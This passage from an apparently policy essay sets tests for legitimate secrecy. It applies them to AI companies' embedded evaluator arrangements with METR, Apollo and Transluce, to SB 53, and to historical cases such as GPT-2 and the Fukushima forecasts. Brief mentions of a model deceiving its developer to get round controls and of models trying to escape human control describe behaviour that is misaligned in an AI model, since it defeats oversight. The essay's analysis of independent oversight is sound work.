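An overseer needs both full access and the freedom to speak. Without that freedom, they help keep the secret even if they see everything, and if they can speak freely but see only a few selected documents, they lend credibility to whoever selected them. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", and the test is meant to detect this kind of self-assessment.

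Under the classification order, anyone with authorised access to a secret may challenge its classification, and the agency may not punish them for it. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a classified document and appeal to a panel if the agency refuses. The panel has often been useful to historians, but its members are senior officials from the agencies that do most of the classifying. The Tshwane Principles go further, and call for outside oversight bodies with a legal right to see whatever they need and legal protection for officials who reveal serious wrongdoing.

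SB 53 protects employees who report a danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The protection doesn't cover talking to a newspaper. Most of the engineers who train a model would have to rely on other laws.

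A company can pass this test in bad faith by picking a sympathetic evaluator, narrowing the question, or keeping control of the final text. The terms of its agreement with the evaluator therefore matter more than the evaluator's reputation.

### Who may redact what at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has quickly changed its terms for outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an early version of those terms, for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers could not have judged whether to believe this if METR had been unable to publish the terms.

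In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it kept the power to require redactions.

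METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

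METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic may not have welcomed the second conclusion, but METR published it, which a company able to suppress bad news would probably have prevented.

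METR's reasoning is harder to check. When Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK House of Commons committee, asked about the basis for the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. In the letter, White accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess, but doesn't explain why the committee's members couldn't read the evidence in confidence.

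OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication and redact confidential information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements in more detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms.

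| Arrangement | What the assessors see | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like employees' | Anthropic may redact any non-public information but can't veto the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying training, tests and internal use | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
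| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal one | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish no results about internal-only models |

All three assessors can tell readers when redactions have seriously affected their conclusions. Transluce, which is taking no payment for the pilot, will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. These rights keep the secrets shallow, because readers can see roughly where information is missing. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its arrangement is closer to consulting because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

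The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits because the public knows least about those models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. The committee is meant to be independent of the company's management, but it belongs to the same organisation, and the public can't see what it does with the findings. Such a ban is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR published its conclusions about the risks.

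Staff at OpenAI may also find it hard to speak to the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee with a serious complaint is unlikely to want. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

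Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed standards, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If evaluators base a judgement on hidden evidence, everyone else has to trust them, and the field can't develop standards by debating that evidence. METR's experience supports this worry, because much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and other experts might have read it differently.

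### Is there an end date, or a sign that the wait is over?

Temporary secrecy can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, unless a date or an observable condition is set for ending it. The classification order requires officials to set a date or event for declassification at the start. It also automatically declassifies historically valuable records after 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can get exemptions, most of which end after 50 years. Similarly, the 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act stops agencies from withholding records as internal deliberations once the records are 25 years old.

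An official who sets an end date 25 years away will probably have retired before it arrives. A good end date depends on how long secrecy is likely to keep reducing the danger. Suppose that each month there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker independently finds a secret software flaw. After three months, there is about an 86 per cent chance that the secrecy still protects anyone. If AI raises the monthly chance of discovery to 40 per cent, that figure falls to about 22 per cent, and most of the waiting has only left users exposed.

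In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero was replacing the disclosure schedule of 90 days plus 30 that it had followed since 2021. AI helps attackers find flaws faster and work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so keeping the details quiet for another 30 days may give users a false sense of secrecy. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

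OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* does not commit to strict timelines. It lists circumstances in which OpenAI may publish a flaw, including with permission from the program's maker or on credible evidence that attackers are already using it. An event can limit secrecy as well as a date can, if outsiders can tell when it has happened. Evidence of an attack meets that standard fairly well. Waiting for the maker's permission lets the company with the defective product decide when the secrecy ends.

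Someone withholding information in bad faith can set a disclosure date and keep postponing it, or choose a condition, such as "when society has adapted", that only they can declare met.

### Does the secret spare the withholder embarrassment or liability?

Outsiders can ask who would have to resign, pay damages or apologise if the information came out. If that person is also deciding whether to release it, someone else should decide. Outsiders who asked this about the plutonium injections would have spotted the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest even without Colonel Haywood's memo.

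The classification order bans classifying information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. Because this rule concerns motive, an official may still classify an embarrassing document if its release would damage national security, and outsiders can rarely prove which consideration came first. The Tshwane Principles are broader and treat a security interest as illegitimate if its "real purpose or primary impact" is to protect officials from embarrassment or conceal wrongdoing. Outsiders can judge impact without proving motive. The secrecy in *Reynolds*, which hid the Air Force's negligence, might well have failed on this ground.

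SB 53 has no equivalent ban, but it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a large developer, defined in the law as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California law deliberately spares companies some embarrassment in exchange for information. They must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports stay confidential, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Many incidents won't reach the office because the definition is narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model counts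 if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, it counts only if it amounts to a catastrophe, such as damage of more than $1 billion, or if the model deceived its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

This test produces many false alarms. For example, an unpatched software flaw embarrasses the company that wrote the program, but there is still a good reason to keep the flaw secret for a month. Someone withholding information in bad faith can pass the test by admitting a small error and hiding a larger one.

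### Does the withholder act as if the danger were real?

A company that believes a model could help someone kill thousands of people should guard the weights closely and limit its own use of the model. An agency that believes a crowd will block the roads should arrange buses. Precautions that cost money are harder to fake than statements, so Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence of concern than an essay.

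SB 53 comes closest to putting this test into law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The framework must cover their internal use of models and the security of unreleased weights. Outsiders can compare what a company does with what it promised. But each company writes its own framework, so it can comply easily by promising little.

The test only shows whether the people withholding information are sincere. Thailand's forecasters sincerely feared that people would panic, but they were still wrong to stay silent. Guards and locked cabinets also don't show that a document is dangerous, because a humiliating one can be protected in the same way.

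### Five cases

In this table, "yes" means that the withholder passed the test.

| Test | Bank loans, 2008 | GPT-2, 2019 | Fukushima forecasts, 2011 | Robertson Panel's advice, 1953 | Internal AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a specific harm | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Made the secret's existence public | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tried partial, delayed or tiered disclosure | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
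| Let an independent person see everything and speak | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Set an end date or sign | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Did not spare itself embarrassment or liability | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Acted as if the danger were real | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Keeping **the bank loans** secret was legitimate caution that lasted too long. The Bank of England feared a specific harm, a bank run, and lent heavily to prevent it. The other officials who knew were also running the rescue, so nobody independent could object. Disclosure might also have disrupted Lloyds TSB's takeover of HBOS, which ministers wanted. The reason for secrecy became much weaker once both banks had repaid their loans, but the Bank kept the loans secret for months afterwards.

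Withholding **GPT-2** was also mostly caution, with weak evidence behind it. OpenAI was open about what it was withholding and wasn't hiding a failure. But it didn't show how likely misuse was, and at first it set a date only for another discussion, not for a release. Outside researchers tested the model later, but OpenAI alone decided when to release it. EFF was not convinced that any single research organisation could objectively assess the effects of its own work. Giving journalists early access also fits badly with the belief that the model was dangerous, though letting a journalist try it is less risky than giving a propagandist a copy.

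**The Fukushima forecasts** fail almost every test. The public could know that Japan had a forecasting system, but evacuees did not know that it was producing maps of where the wind would carry the radiation. Officials could have published the plume's direction with a warning that the doses were unknown. They also did not use the maps to plan safer routes, as they would have if they had seriously feared that publishing them would cause a dangerous rush. The official inquiry found confusion, so this result does not imply a conspiracy, and the sixth test is marked "unclear" for the same reason. Residents were in the same position whether officials hid the maps deliberately or neglected them.

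The Robertson Panel's advice mixed caution with control. Its concern about air defence channels identified a specific harm, but its fear of mass hysteria had almost no evidence. The plan to explain sightings counts as partial disclosure, while the advice to watch civilian clubs was an attempt to control people who had done nothing wrong. The panel also gave a timescale, which the CIA let pass. By the 1970s the secrecy was mainly protecting the agency from questions about its own role.

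**Internal AI models** are the least settled case. Keeping the weights private passes most of the tests, since the public knows that the models exist and companies have described some plausible misuse. Withholding evidence about how the models behave is harder to defend. Evaluators see some of it, but the companies control much of what evaluators may publish, and there is no set date for releasing the rest. Companies have disclosed some embarrassing incidents, but outsiders can't tell how many they have kept secret. Companies also restrict the models' release while continuing to use them for research. Patel thinks this is inconsistent, but that depends on whether the danger comes from hostile customers or from the model itself.

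Adding up the marks would be a mistake. The bank loans score only slightly better than internal AI models, but the loans were a finished event that Parliament could examine a year later. Companies are using today's internal models to build the next ones, so a mistake could spread before anyone outside the companies could notice it.

### Where the tests conflict

The Bank of England could not have fully passed the second test in October 2008. If it had announced that it was lending to two unnamed banks, customers might have withdrawn their money from every bank. Thompson's remedy is better. The Bank would settle the rules in public beforehand, then tell someone outside the rescue each time it used them. This works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

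Naming a specific harm can make it harder to contain. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly without giving away the information Anthropic had asked it to remove. In that position, whoever withholds the information should explain the harm in full to an independent person and give the public a vaguer version. A secret becomes less secure as more people know it, so a company worried about theft has reason to tell few outsiders. But it should still be able to tell some, given how many employees already have access.

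An end date for secrecy can arrive before the danger has gone. Security researchers accept that risk when they set a 90-day deadline for publishing a software flaw, but nobody should accept it for a method of making a pathogen, which would still be dangerous. For secrets like that, it makes more sense to set a date for an independent review than for publication.

The hardest conflict is between candour and accountability. A company might report a failure honestly only if the regulator keeps the report confidential, as California's SB 53 assumes, but confidentiality also spares the company criticism it may deserve. Confidentiality is justified if the regulator learns things it otherwise wouldn't and can force the company to act on them. SB 53 requires companies to report, but gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, no power to stop a company from using a model.
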